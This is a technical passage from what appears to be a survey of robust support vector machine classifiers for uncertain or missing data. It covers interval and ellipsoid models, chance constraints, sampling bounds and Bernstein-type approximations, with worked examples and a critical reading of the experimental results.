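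Boxes suit measurements that come with an error bar for each feature. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis worked out this case in *Robust Classification with Interval Data* (2003). As Santosa (2005) describes the model in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, each entry of the data has its own standard error σ_ij, and a common factor r scales them all. The recorded value may be off by up to rσ_ij in either direction. The classifier minimizes the worst total hinge loss, which is the sum of the slacks that the points need:

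Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + r Σ_j σ_ij|w_j|).

Each entry varies independently, so this sum is the true worst case. El Ghaoui and colleagues applied the same idea to the loss functions of logistic regression and the minimax probability machine.

The term r Σ_j σ_ij|w_j| protects a box with a single constraint, whereas directly requiring the margin at every corner would take 2^n constraints in n dimensions. The worst corner depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, and the term accounts for that corner whatever w is.

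*Interval discriminant analysis using Support Vector Machines* (Angulo, Anguita and González, 2007) compared the sizes of the resulting problems. Its preferred version writes w as the difference of two non-negative vectors, which turns the absolute values into sums. For 100 boxes with 20 features, the paper's formulas give the following counts, without slacks.

| How the problem represents the boxes | Unknowns | Constraints |
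|---|---|---|
| One constraint per corner | 20 | 104,857,600 |
| A set of multipliers for each box | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| w as a difference of two vectors | 40 | 140 |

Boxes can also represent missing values, with each missing entry replaced by an interval covering the feature's plausible range. *Classification problems with imprecise data through separating hyperplanes* (2007) extended margin maximization to interval data and found the method useful in practice for databases with missing values.

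### How unequal boxes tilt the line

For one positive point at (1, 1) and one negative point at (−1, −1), the ordinary SVM gives w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, so the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

Now suppose the first coordinate of each point may be off by 0.5 while the second is exact. Symmetry keeps b at zero. For non-negative weights, both margin constraints become

w₁ + w₂ − 0.5w₁ ≥ 1, or 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

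The shortest w that satisfies this is (0.4, 0.8). The reliable coordinate now has twice the weight of the unreliable one, and the slope of the boundary has changed from −1 to −0.5. The boundary is halfway between the closest positions the two points can take, (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1).

If only the positive point is uncertain, the closest positions are (0.5, 1) and (−1, −1). The line turns less and also moves away from the uncertain point.

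| Uncertain points | w | b | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |
| Both | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the positive one | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.12 | −0.75 |

With errors this small, tilting the line gains little. When both points are uncertain, their worst positions are 1.12 from the tilted line and 1.06 from the original diagonal, and both lines classify every possible position correctly. Once the half-width reaches 1, the boundary is horizontal and gives the first coordinate no weight. If the half-width exceeds 2, this horizontal line still classifies every possible position correctly, but the diagonal gets some wrong.

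### Sparse classifiers and bounded errors

Dropping unreliable features is attractive in molecular profiling, where a laboratory measures thousands of genes or proteins in perhaps a few dozen tissue samples. Biologists want a classifier that uses only a handful of these genes or proteins, partly because those few are candidates for further study. In *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers*, Bhattacharyya, Grate and colleagues (2004) placed an ellipsoid around each sample and minimized the 1-norm of w instead of its Euclidean length. The 1-norm makes the classifier sparse, meaning that most weights are zero. The ellipsoid term alone usually shrinks weights without making them zero.

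The result is a second-order cone program. On gene-expression profiles from breast cancer studies, the robust classifier generalized better than the same sparse classifier without ellipsoids. The error ellipsoids were not known for these samples, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimated their parameters from the data using rules of thumb. The improvement therefore supports the combination of the ellipsoids and those rules, but does not show that the ellipsoids described the measurement errors correctly.

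Trafalis and Alwazzi (2003), in *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors*, combined a 1-norm objective with spheres. They wanted to know how stable the solution of a linear-programming SVM remains when the inputs move by a bounded amount. In the form that Santosa gives, their problem is

minimize ‖w‖₁ + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) − r‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

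Equal spheres can change the hyperplane here, unlike in the hard-margin SVM, because the objective and the penalty use different norms. In the two-point example with exact data, every pair of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 minimizes ‖w‖₁, so the vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines are all optimal. Even a tiny sphere around each point leaves only the diagonal optimal, because it is farthest from both points.

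Trafalis and Gilbert further developed the theory for bounded perturbations in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006), which also covers regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class. *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* groups the models of Trafalis and his co-workers under robust optimization for norm-bounded perturbations.

### Polyhedral sets as prior knowledge

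Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2003) arrived at similar constraints for a different reason in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*. They wanted to train an SVM on rules as well as examples. A doctor may know that a certain combination of measurements always indicates disease, even if no patient in the training set has that combination. If linear inequalities can express the rule, it describes a polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ d}, and the classifier should put the whole polyhedron on one side of the decision boundary.

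For a non-empty polyhedron with label +1, the requirement w·x + b ≥ 1 holds throughout exactly when there is a vector u of non-negative multipliers with

w = −Aᵀu and b − d·u ≥ 1.

For any x in the polyhedron, w·x + b = −u·(Ax) + b. Since Ax ≤ d and u ≥ 0, this is at least b − d·u, which is at least 1. This proves one direction, and the other follows from Farkas's theorem, a basic result on systems of linear inequalities. Both conditions are linear in w, b and u, so the SVM remains a quadratic program.

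A box is a polyhedron with two inequalities per feature, which is how Angulo and colleagues obtained the middle row of the table of problem sizes. Other polyhedra may be unbounded. Suppose the rule is that every patient with x₁ ≥ 5 is ill, whatever the value of x₂. Then A = (−1, 0) and d = −5, so w = (u, 0). The classifier can give no weight to x₂, because any nonzero weight would put some distant part of the region on the wrong side. Adding realistic limits on x₂ to the rule lets the classifier use that feature again. Without such limits, a rule can restrict the classifier much more than its author intends.

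### Bi and Zhang's optimistic alternative

All the models so far place each uncertain point in its worst position. Bi and Zhang (2004), in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, did the opposite and let each point move to its most favourable position. With a sphere of radius r_i around point i, their constraint is

y_i(w·x_i + b) + r_i‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ_i.

Only the sign of the sphere term has changed, so the margin must now hold for at least one possible position instead of all of them.

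For example, suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and a point with r_i = 2 is on the wrong side of the boundary, with y_i(w·x_i + b) = −0.5. The ordinary SVM gives it a slack of 1.5. The worst-case model gives it 3.5, so the least reliable point in the data may have the greatest influence on the boundary. Bi and Zhang's model gives it no slack, because its true position could easily be on the correct side.

This favourable assumption is reasonable if the aim is to recover a pattern that measurement error has blurred, because a badly measured point on the wrong side is weak evidence against a boundary that fits the accurate points well. It is most reasonable when the training data are noisier than the data the classifier will later be used on. If future inputs have the same errors, or if someone might choose them to cause a mistake, the assumption provides no protection. *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with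 Uncertainties* objects that the model cannot guarantee good performance over the uncertainty set. Utkin and Coolen later treated the two attitudes, which they called pessimistic and optimistic, as opposite extremes for interval data.

The change of sign also makes the problem non-convex. Consider a single feature, a positive point recorded at 0 with radius 1, and b = 0. Without slack, the constraint is |w| ≥ 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 satisfy it, but their average, w = 0, does not. Bi and Zhang therefore alternated between two easy steps. They trained an ordinary SVM with the displacements fixed, then held w fixed and moved each point by r_i in the direction that most increased its margin. This procedure can stop at a suboptimal solution.

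Santosa used the favourable sign too, but called the result a robust SVM. Its reported margin grows by 2r, whereas the margin in Trafalis and Alwazzi's model shrinks by 2r. On radar data for predicting tornadoes, with 749 training cases and 18,202 test cases, the error was 1.21% with no uncertainty. It rose to 3.9% when r² was 0.5, fell to 0.9% when r² was 2, and jumped to 27.6% when r² was 3. Santosa picked the radius with the lowest error on the test cases and compared its 0.9% with other methods, which makes the comparison too favourable to the robust SVM. The erratic results also suggest that a radius chosen this way might not work well on new data.

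### Choosing the size of the sets

Ideally, the sets are based on knowledge of the measurements. In the interval model of El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis, the standard errors determine the shape of each box, and only the factor r must still be chosen. When no error estimates exist, the usual method is validation, which means training the classifier with several values of r and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This may well improve accuracy, but it makes r a tuning parameter like C, and the chosen value does not necessarily reflect how far off the measurements could be.

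If the sets are too large, a hard-margin problem has no solution. For equal spheres, the limit on their radius is half the margin of the ordinary SVM. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020), in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*, study this limit for a much wider range of problems. They compute it exactly for linear programs by solving a second-order cone program, and give computable bounds for several other classes, including uncertain SVMs. In one of their examples, two constraints allow x to lie anywhere from −3 to 0. This interval shrinks as the uncertainty grows. At a radius of √2 only x = −1 is left, and beyond that there is no solution.

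A soft-margin problem always has a solution, but with large sets it may be useless. Suppose there are N points, half in each class, with class means m₊ and m₋ and a sphere of radius r around every point. Each slack is at least 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + r‖w‖. When we add these up, the offset cancels, and the total slack is at least

N − (N/2) w·(m₊ − m₋) + Nr‖w‖.

The product w·(m₊ − m₋) is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the means. If r is at least half that distance, no w can bring the total below N, which w = 0 achieves. Training then returns w = 0 for every value of C, and the classifier gives all points the same label. If r is smaller, a short w pointing from the negative mean to the positive one does better than w = 0, so half the distance is the exact threshold. With boxes, training returns w = 0 when the average half-width of every feature is at least half the difference between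 the class means in that feature.

This threshold is easy to exceed when there are many features. In the artificial Twonorm problem, the class means are 4 apart, so the largest useful radius is 2. If we treated all the spread within the classes as measurement error, a typical error would have a length of about 4.5, because the errors in all 20 features add to the length. Spheres of that size would reduce w to zero. Yet linear classifiers get about 96% of the test points right, because random noise rarely lines up with w.

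### Results on 75 data sets

Most of the early experiments used only a few data sets. In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) ran a comparison on 75 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They used 60% of each data set for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits.

Their version puts a box with the same half-width r in every feature around every point and minimizes the total slack, without the term ½‖w‖². They left the term out because the margin already amounts to protection against noise, so keeping it would count that protection twice. They criticized earlier robust SVMs, including those of Trafalis and Gilbert, for this double counting. The criticism is convincing for equal spheres. When the sets differ between points, the protection is not counted twice, because the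 sets describe the known errors and ½‖w‖² widens the gap that remains between the sets.

Compared with an SVM that had neither boxes nor a penalty on w, the box classifier was more accurate on 37 data sets, less accurate on 19 and equally accurate on 19. Validation could always select r = 0, which gives the unprotected classifier, so the 19 losses are cases where it selected the wrong radius. Some gains were large. On the cylinder bands data set, which covers printing faults and has more features than records, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.6%.

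But an SVM with no penalty on w is a weak baseline, especially when there are many features. A fairer comparison is with the 1-norm SVM, which minimizes ‖w‖₁ plus C times the total slack. Across all 75 data sets, the average accuracies of the 1-norm SVM and the box classifier differed by only 0.2 ± 0.4 percentage points. The following are some of the larger differences on individual data sets.

| Data set | No penalty or boxes | Equal boxes | 1-norm SVM |
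|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder bands | 55.6% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Flags | 69.2% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Sonar | 70.7% | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Hill-valley | 58.8% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| Monks 1 | 82.4% | 73.6% | 69.6% |

The close agreement on average is not surprising. With equal boxes, every point whose box reaches into the strip adds r‖w‖₁ to the total slack, so k such points give a total penalty of kr‖w‖₁. This has the same form as the penalty in the 1-norm SVM, except that k depends on the classifier, because points far from the boundary add nothing.

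The improvement of 5.3 percentage points that Bertsimas and colleagues highlight is for a different classifier, which also allows a limited number of training labels to be wrong. It is the average gain over the SVM without a penalty on 21 data sets with many features or low accuracy. On the other 54 data sets, the average change was −0.2 points. Bertsimas and colleagues chose the rule that separates the two groups by hand after seeing the results, so the gain might be smaller on new data sets that meet the same rule.

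The classifier with both kinds of protection did better than the 1-norm SVM on 26 data sets and worse on 35. In the group where it should help most, the detailed results show an average gain of 0.5 ± 1.1 points, although the paper's introduction gives 2.1. Protection against wrong labels also made training much slower. On a data set with 12,960 points, it raised the solution time from 0.05 to 59 seconds, while boxes alone raised it to 0.36 seconds.

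In an artificial test with two clusters and ten randomly labelled outliers, boxes reduced the error only from 2.57% to 2.52%, while protection against wrong labels reduced it to 2.40%. Boxes were the wrong kind of set here because the outliers resemble labelling mistakes more than small measurement errors.

These experiments are good evidence that equal boxes work about as well as ordinary regularization on standard data. They provide little evidence about the 2003 interval model, whose main advantage is that it can treat some measurements as more reliable than others. Bertsimas and colleagues had no error estimates for individual entries and used a single r for each data set, so their classifier treated all measurements as equally reliable.

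## Chance constraints for each training point, 2004 to 2006

With many features, uncertainty sets large enough to cover typical errors can reduce w to zero, as the spheres did on Twonorm. Chance constraints are less strict because they only require the margin to hold with a stated probability.

Let the true position x_i of training point i be random, with mean x̄_i and covariance matrix Σ_i. The chance constraint requires y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The failure probability ε can differ between points, and a point with no uncertainty keeps its ordinary constraint. Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, solved the classification problem with these constraints for Gaussian errors. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for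 Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, extended the method to every distribution with a given mean and covariance.

### One constraint with two multipliers

The constraint depends on x_i only through the score y_i(w·x_i + b). The score has mean y_i(w·x̄_i + b) and standard deviation ‖Σ_i^(1/2)w‖. The mean score therefore exceeds the required level 1 − ξ_i by

d = (y_i(w·x̄_i + b) − 1 + ξ_i) / ‖Σ_i^(1/2)w‖

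standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, the score falls short with probability Φ(−d), which is at most ε exactly when d ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). If only the mean and covariance are known, the largest possible probability is 1/(1 + d²), by the same bound as in the minimax probability machine. It is at most ε exactly when d ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε). Either way, the constraint is

y_i(w·x̄_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + κ‖Σ_i^(1/2)w‖,

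with κ = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) for Gaussian errors and κ = √((1 − ε)/ε) for arbitrary ones.

This is the robust constraint for an ellipsoid, so requiring the margin with probability 1 − ε is the same as requiring it everywhere in an ellipsoid of size κ around x̄_i. Training is still a second-order cone program, with one cone constraint for each uncertain point.

| Failure probability ε | κ for Gaussian errors | κ for any distribution |
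|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 |

The notation in Shivaswamy and colleagues' 2006 paper is confusing because κ is the failure probability in the main constraint but the success probability in the formulas for the multiplier, γ.

For a given multiplier κ, both assumptions produce the same classifier, and only the failure probability differs. When κ is 3, that probability is at most 10% for any distribution, or 0.13% for Gaussian errors. Someone who picks κ by validation doesn't need to choose between the assumptions.

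The choice between the Gaussian and distribution-free versions matters to someone who fixes ε in advance. Suppose we again treat all the spread within the Twonorm classes as measurement error, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 20 features. The ellipsoids are then spheres of radius κ, and training returns w = 0 once κ reaches 2. With ε = 0.05, the Gaussian version has κ = 1.64 and still gives a useful classifier, but the distribution-free version has κ = 4.36 and returns w = 0. It would need an ε above 0.2 to bring κ below 2.

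### The limits of the guarantee

The probability in each chance constraint refers to the true position of a single training point, not to a new example. Bounding the probability that any of the points violates its margin constraint requires a joint constraint, which is harder to handle.

Slack weakens the guarantee further. The constraint requires the score to be at least 1 − ξ_i with probability at least 1 − ε. If ξ_i is at most 1, this threshold is nonnegative, so the point is on the correct side of the boundary with at least that probability. Once ξ_i exceeds 1, the threshold is negative, and a misclassified position can still meet it.

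When κ = 3, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 for any distribution, a point whose score has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 needs a slack of 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. With this slack, the constraint guarantees only that the score is at least −1 with probability at least 90%. The mean is on the correct side of the boundary but only one standard deviation from it, so the worst-case probability of error is 50%. With Gaussian errors it would be 16%.

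A slack above 1 means that part of the point's ellipsoid is on the wrong side of the boundary. Requiring a smaller failure probability makes the ellipsoids larger and more likely to cross the boundary, so fewer points may have any guarantee. In a course report on the 2006 paper, Andrzejewski asked whether a large multiplier could leave the problem without a solution. The slacks prevent this, but training can still end at w = 0.

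Setting ε = 0.5 in the Gaussian version makes κ zero and gives the ordinary SVM, trained on the means x̄_i. If ε is larger, the required success probability is below one half and κ is negative. The constraint then takes the same form as Bi and Zhang's optimistic one, which makes the problem non-convex. Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubted that anyone would want a constraint that holds only with low probability. The distribution-free κ is never negative, and it reaches zero only at ε = 1, where the required success probability is zero.

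With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and each point needs one cone constraint for every wrong class. Classifying the ten digits takes nine constraints per point. If each constraint may fail with probability ε, the probability that at least one wrong class scores higher than the correct class can be as high as 9ε.

### Filling gaps without trusting the filler

Chance constraints require a mean and a covariance matrix for every uncertain point, and most data sets don't include them. But when the uncertainty comes from missing values, both can be estimated from the rest of the data. Imputation, the usual remedy, replaces each missing value with an estimate and then treats the estimate as a measurement. Both papers use the estimate along with a measure of its uncertainty.

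Suppose that a class has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an example from this class, split the features into the available ones, marked a, and the missing ones, marked m. If the class is Gaussian, the missing values have the conditional mean

μ_m + Σ_ma Σ_aa⁻¹(x_a − μ_a)

and the conditional covariance

Σ_mm − Σ_ma Σ_aa⁻¹ Σ_am.

The first formula fills the gaps in x̄_i by linear regression of the missing features on the available ones. The second gives the part of Σ_i for the missing features, and all other entries are zero. The ellipsoid therefore extends only in the directions of the missing features. Complete examples keep the ordinary margin constraint. Setting κ = 0 for the others gives plain imputation followed by an SVM.

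For example, suppose a class has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a patient's first measurement is 2 and the second is missing, the conditional mean of the second is 1.6 and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. With κ = 3, the classifier must allow for any value between −0.2 and 3.4. Without the correlation, the range would be −3 to 3.

μ and Σ have to be estimated from the same incomplete data. Both papers use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a rough guess of μ and Σ, fills in the missing values, recomputes μ and Σ, and repeats until they settle. As the papers sketch it, the recomputation uses only the completed data, whereas a full EM step would also add each example's conditional covariance when computing Σ. Without it, the filled-in values vary less than real ones would, so the estimated variances and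 the ellipsoids are too small.

The claim to cover any distribution is also weaker here than in the general theorem. If a class is not Gaussian, the true conditional mean may not be linear in the available features, and the conditional covariance may depend on their values. The formulas then describe the errors correctly only on average over the class, but the chance constraint needs them to be correct for each example.

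A new example with missing values is difficult to classify because the formulas require the mean and covariance of its class, and its class is unknown. The method fills the gaps twice, once assuming the example is positive and once assuming it is negative. It then keeps the version that is more standard deviations from the boundary and predicts the side that version is on. Andrzejewski noticed that the method can fill the gaps assuming the example is positive and then classify the result as negative.

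### Experiments with deleted values

The 2004 experiments used three complete data sets from the Irvine repository: Pima, Ionosphere and Heart. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deleted half of the features, chosen at random, from either 50% or 90% of the examples. They trained on nine tenths of the data and averaged the results over ten random repetitions. Their main measure was a worst-case error, which counts a test example as wrong if its ellipsoid crosses the boundary, even when its centre is on the correct side. By this measure, the robust classifier was marginally better than imputation when 50% of the examples were incomplete, and clearly better when 90% were. The robust classifier's ordinary error did not increase as the required probability rose.

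The 2006 experiments began with images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8. Shivaswamy and colleagues deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and filled them in by linear regression. They then compared an SVM trained on the filled-in images with robust classifiers whose multipliers ranged up to 5. In every test image, they also deleted 75% of the pixels at random. They repeated this ten times and measured three kinds of error:

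- the actual error, the share of wrong predictions after filling the gaps;
- the expected error, the share of each ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side;
- the worst-case error, which is 1 for an example if any part of its ellipsoid is on the wrong side.

The robust classifier did better on all three. The paper also shows ten damaged digits that only the robust classifier got right, but no examples of the reverse.

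On Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar, half of the features were missing from 50% or 90% of the training examples and from every test example. In the plots of actual error, the robust classifier with a suitable multiplier came very close to an SVM trained and tested on the complete data, which would mean that it recovered most of the accuracy lost through the missing values.

These results appear only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The worst-case curves are also a poor basis for comparison. An ellipsoid reaches the wrong side of the boundary exactly when its example needs slack above 1, and the robust classifier is trained to keep the total slack small. Because the measure is so close to its training objective, the robust classifier should do better than an SVM that ignores the ellipsoids.

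The actual error is a fairer test, and the evidence there is positive but limited. A multiplier counts as suitable if it does well on the test curve, and the paper describes no separate validation step for choosing it. This choice matters because, as Andrzejewski observed, the advantage often appears only above a certain value of the multiplier. The test sets are also small. A tenth of Sonar is about 21 examples, or 210 predictions over ten repetitions, so a measured error rate of 35% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The vertical axis of the Sonar plot with fewer missing values covers only 12 points. Comparing both classifiers on the same splits removes some of this noise, but small gaps between the curves are still weak evidence of a real difference.

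The multipliers in these three plots also stop at 1.4, which corresponds to a success probability of 92% for Gaussian errors but only 66% for arbitrary distributions. Guaranteeing 95% for any distribution would need a multiplier three times as large, and only the digit experiment included one.

All the experiments deleted values at random, but real data are often missing for a reason. A doctor may order an expensive test only for patients who already seem ill, so the recorded results are unrepresentative of healthy patients. Andrzejewski raised this problem of unrepresentative examples and also pointed out that every value in the experiments was either exact or missing. The method was also meant for noisy measurements, but neither paper tested it on them.

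Later work on missing data kept the basic idea. *RIFLE* (2021) credits robust SVMs with not carrying the imputation error into the classification step. The 2006 method does carry it over if its estimates are bad, because its ellipsoids are centred on imputed values and get their shape from estimated covariances. *RIFLE*'s own robust framework also works with models other than SVMs. It reports its clearest gains over standard imputation software when many values are missing, which agrees with the pattern from 2004. *RIGID* (2022) treats linear regression in much the same way as the 2006 paper treats classification. It can be read as filling each gap with the conditional mean and then fitting a robust regression that uses the conditional statistics of the missing entries, all in one convex problem.

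Shivaswamy and colleagues had already proposed two regression methods of their own. One limits how far the prediction is likely to move when the input differs from its mean. If this movement may exceed θ with probability at most ε, Chebyshev's inequality gives the sufficient condition

‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ ≤ θ√ε.

The other limits the prediction error itself, so it combines the variance of the prediction with the squared error at the mean. Both methods beat ordinary support vector regression on artificial data and on Boston house prices, but the plots for that comparison show only worst-case errors and similar quantities that they were designed to limit, not the plain error on test data.

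### Sampling the constraints

Some kinds of uncertainty don't fit an ellipsoid. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small rotation or a change of slant, and the set of images these changes produce is curved. An ellipsoid large enough to contain it would include many images that are nothing like a 3. Graepel and Herbrich had described such sets with polynomials, but the resulting semidefinite programs were practical only for tens to hundreds of examples.

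Shivaswamy and colleagues suggested sampling instead. Their method draws N random positions for each uncertain point, for instance by rotating the image through N random angles, and imposes the ordinary margin constraint at each one. This gives a standard SVM problem with more constraints, which any SVM solver can handle.

The question is how large N must be. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, proved a general answer for convex problems with n unknowns. If

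N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε),

then with confidence at least 1 − β, the solution violates a newly drawn constraint with probability at most ε.

The proof uses a property that is familiar from support vectors. In a convex problem with n unknowns, at most n constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others changes nothing. So some group of n samples fixes the solution on its own. If that solution violates new constraints with a probability above ε, the other N − n samples all satisfy it by luck with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−n). Adding this up over all possible groups of n samples bounds the probability of a bad solution by

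C(N, n)(1 − ε)^(N−n),

where C(N, n) is the number of such groups. The formula for N makes this at most β.

For 10 unknowns, ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, the formula requires 1,680 samples. The version printed in the 2006 paper has ln(1/ε) in place of ln(2/ε) and gives about 1,400. Both numbers are larger than necessary. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later replaced the bound with the tail of a binomial distribution,

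Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1,

which is exact for problems where n constraints always determine the solution. By this formula, about 371 samples are enough in the example.

Even so, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, and each uncertain point needs its own set. With 371 samples for each of 100 uncertain points, the problem has 37,100 linear constraints, while the ellipsoid version has 100 cone constraints. Sampling is worthwhile mainly when there is no simple formula for the worst case. Shivaswamy and colleagues left its use in classification to future work and reported no experiments with it.

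A guarantee based on samples also depends on how they were drawn. In a 20-dimensional box of half-width s, with every weight equal to 1, the largest value of w·δ is 20s, at a corner. If points are drawn uniformly from the box, w·δ has a standard deviation of about 2.6s, and its largest value among 1,680 samples will usually be below 10s. A classifier trained with these samples would be safe against random positions in the box but could fail badly at the corners.

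Campi and Garatti (2021), in *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation*, extended the theory to problems with slack, including the soft-margin SVM, where the training examples are the samples. The probability that a new example violates its constraint can be estimated from the complexity of the solution, which can be computed from the data without knowing the distribution. As the training set grows, this probability approaches the complexity divided by the number of examples.

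### One constraint per cluster

Chance constraints can also make training cheaper. Saketha Nath, Bhattacharyya and Murty (2006), in *Clustering based large margin classification*, replaced the training points with clusters. They assumed that each class is a mixture of round clusters and used BIRCH, a fast clustering algorithm for large data sets, to estimate the mean μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of each cluster. A cluster with label y_k then needs only one constraint,

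y_k(w·μ_k + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_k + κσ_k‖w‖,

where κ = √((1 − ε)/ε) as before. If the slack is at most 1, a random member of the cluster is on the correct side with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the cluster's distribution.

Here the randomness comes from differences among the members of a cluster, which σ_k measures, and the positions of the points may be perfectly accurate. The method is a compromise between the SVM, which has a constraint for every point, and the minimax probability machine, which summarizes each class with a single mean and covariance. Using more clusters makes each one smaller, so the constraints are less conservative, but the problem takes longer to solve. With ε = 0.1, a cluster needs no slack if its mean is at least 3σ_k beyond the edge of the strip, so wider clusters must be farther away.

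The size of the optimization problem depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. In the 2006 experiments, on real and artificial data, the method trained faster than SVM solvers and reached similar accuracy. Saketha Nath's thesis, *Learning Algorithms Using Chance-Constrained Programs* (2010), published under the surname Jagarlapudi, reports speed-ups of up to 10,000 times. These speed-ups required specialized solvers, which rely on rewriting the kernel version as a problem with a single cone constraint.

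Like the minimax probability machine, the method relies on estimated means and variances, which may be wrong. In *Robust formulations for clustering-based large-scale classification*, Jagarlapudi, Ben-Tal and Bhattacharyya (2013) therefore required each constraint to hold for all moments in a confidence set around the estimates. They proposed two such sets, both of which again lead to second-order cone programs when the clusters are round Gaussians. In their experiments, the corrected classifiers were about as accurate when given erroneous moments as a classifier given the true ones.

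## Bernstein bounds and less cautious classifiers, 2006 to 2011

A box limits how far off each measurement can be, but it doesn't reflect how unlikely it is that all of them are off by the maximum at once. The Chebyshev constraint uses the mean and covariance of the errors, but not any limit on their size.

Suppose a training point has 100 features, each with weight 1. Each measurement can be off by at most 1 in either direction, and the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. The box adds 100 to the required margin, which is the amount the score falls if every error takes its worst value. For uncorrelated errors and a failure probability ε of 0.001, the Chebyshev constraint adds about 190, even though the errors together can't lower the score by more than 100.

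*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) showed how to use the ranges and means of random variables together. Its method builds on Sergei Bernstein's inequalities, which bound the probability that a sum of independent random variables ends up far from its mean. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* (Bhadra, Saketha Nath and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to classifiers, using the range and mean of each uncertain measurement. *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization* (Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues, 2010) developed the approach further. Earlier learning algorithms with chance constraints had relied on Chebyshev bounds.

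### The exponential bound

Take one training point, let x̄ be the mean of its true position, and suppose feature j can differ from x̄_j by at most s_j. The loss in score is then

L = Σ a_j z_j, with a_j = s_j|w_j|.

Here z_j is the error in feature j as a fraction of s_j, with its sign chosen so that a positive value lowers the score. Each z_j is between −1 and 1 and has mean 0. If the score at x̄ exceeds the required level 1 − ξ by m, the margin constraint fails only when L is greater than m, and we want this to happen with probability at most ε.

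For any t > 0, the quantity e^(t(L − m)) is always positive, and it is at least 1 whenever L ≥ m. By Markov's inequality,

Prob{L ≥ m} ≤ e^(−tm) × (mean of e^(tL)).

Other functions could take the place of the exponential. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed that the tightest bound of this kind comes from a piecewise linear function, which leads to a constraint on the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. But that average is hard to compute for a sum of many random terms. The exponential gives a looser bound that is much easier to work with, because it turns the sum into a product. If the errors in different features are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

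mean of e^(tL) = Π (mean of e^(t a_j z_j)).

Each factor is a moment generating function, and the limits on z_j keep it small. Between −1 and 1, the curve e^(uz) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so

e^(uz) ≤ cosh u + z sinh u.

Since z has mean 0, the second term averages to zero. The mean of e^(uz) is therefore at most cosh u, which is at most e^(u²/2), as one can see by comparing the two power series term by term. With u = t a_j in each factor, the bound becomes

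Prob{L ≥ m} ≤ exp(½t²A² − tm), where A² = Σ a_j².

The best exponent is t = m/A², which gives exp(−m²/(2A²)). This is at most ε exactly when m ≥ κA with

κ = √(2 log(1/ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For training point i, the constraint is

y_i(w·x̄_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + κ√(Σ_j s_ij² w_j²).

This is again the robust constraint for an ellipsoid, so training is still a second-order cone program. The ellipsoid's half-axes are κ times the half-widths of the box, and no standard deviations are needed. If the mean is not in the middle of the range, the ellipsoid is still centred on the mean, and s_ij is still half the width of the range.

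Pinter had earlier proposed a similar approximation, but with the exponent fixed in advance. Nemirovski and Shapiro wrote the bound so that it is jointly convex in the decision variables and the scale 1/t. The solver can then optimize the exponent while training the classifier.

### Adding the variance

If only the ranges are known, this method reduces to the box. Knowing the means as well rules out a distribution with all its weight on the worst corner, and the required margin falls from 100 to 24.5 at ε = 0.05. The advantage over the box grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

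The variance helps further. Suppose the standard deviation of z_j is at most σ. The largest possible mean of e^(uz) for u ≥ 0 is then

(e^(−σ²u) + σ²e^u)/(1 + σ²),

which comes from a variable that equals 1 with probability σ²/(1 + σ²) and −σ² otherwise. To keep a cone constraint, we look for the smallest number ν such that this expression is at most e^(ν²u²/2) for every u. (This ν has nothing to do with the one used for errors in the mean of the minimax probability machine.) It works out at

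ν² = (1 − σ⁴)/(4 log(1/σ)),

so ν is at most 1, and it is about 0.65 for σ = 0.6. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with ν_j s_j in place of s_j.

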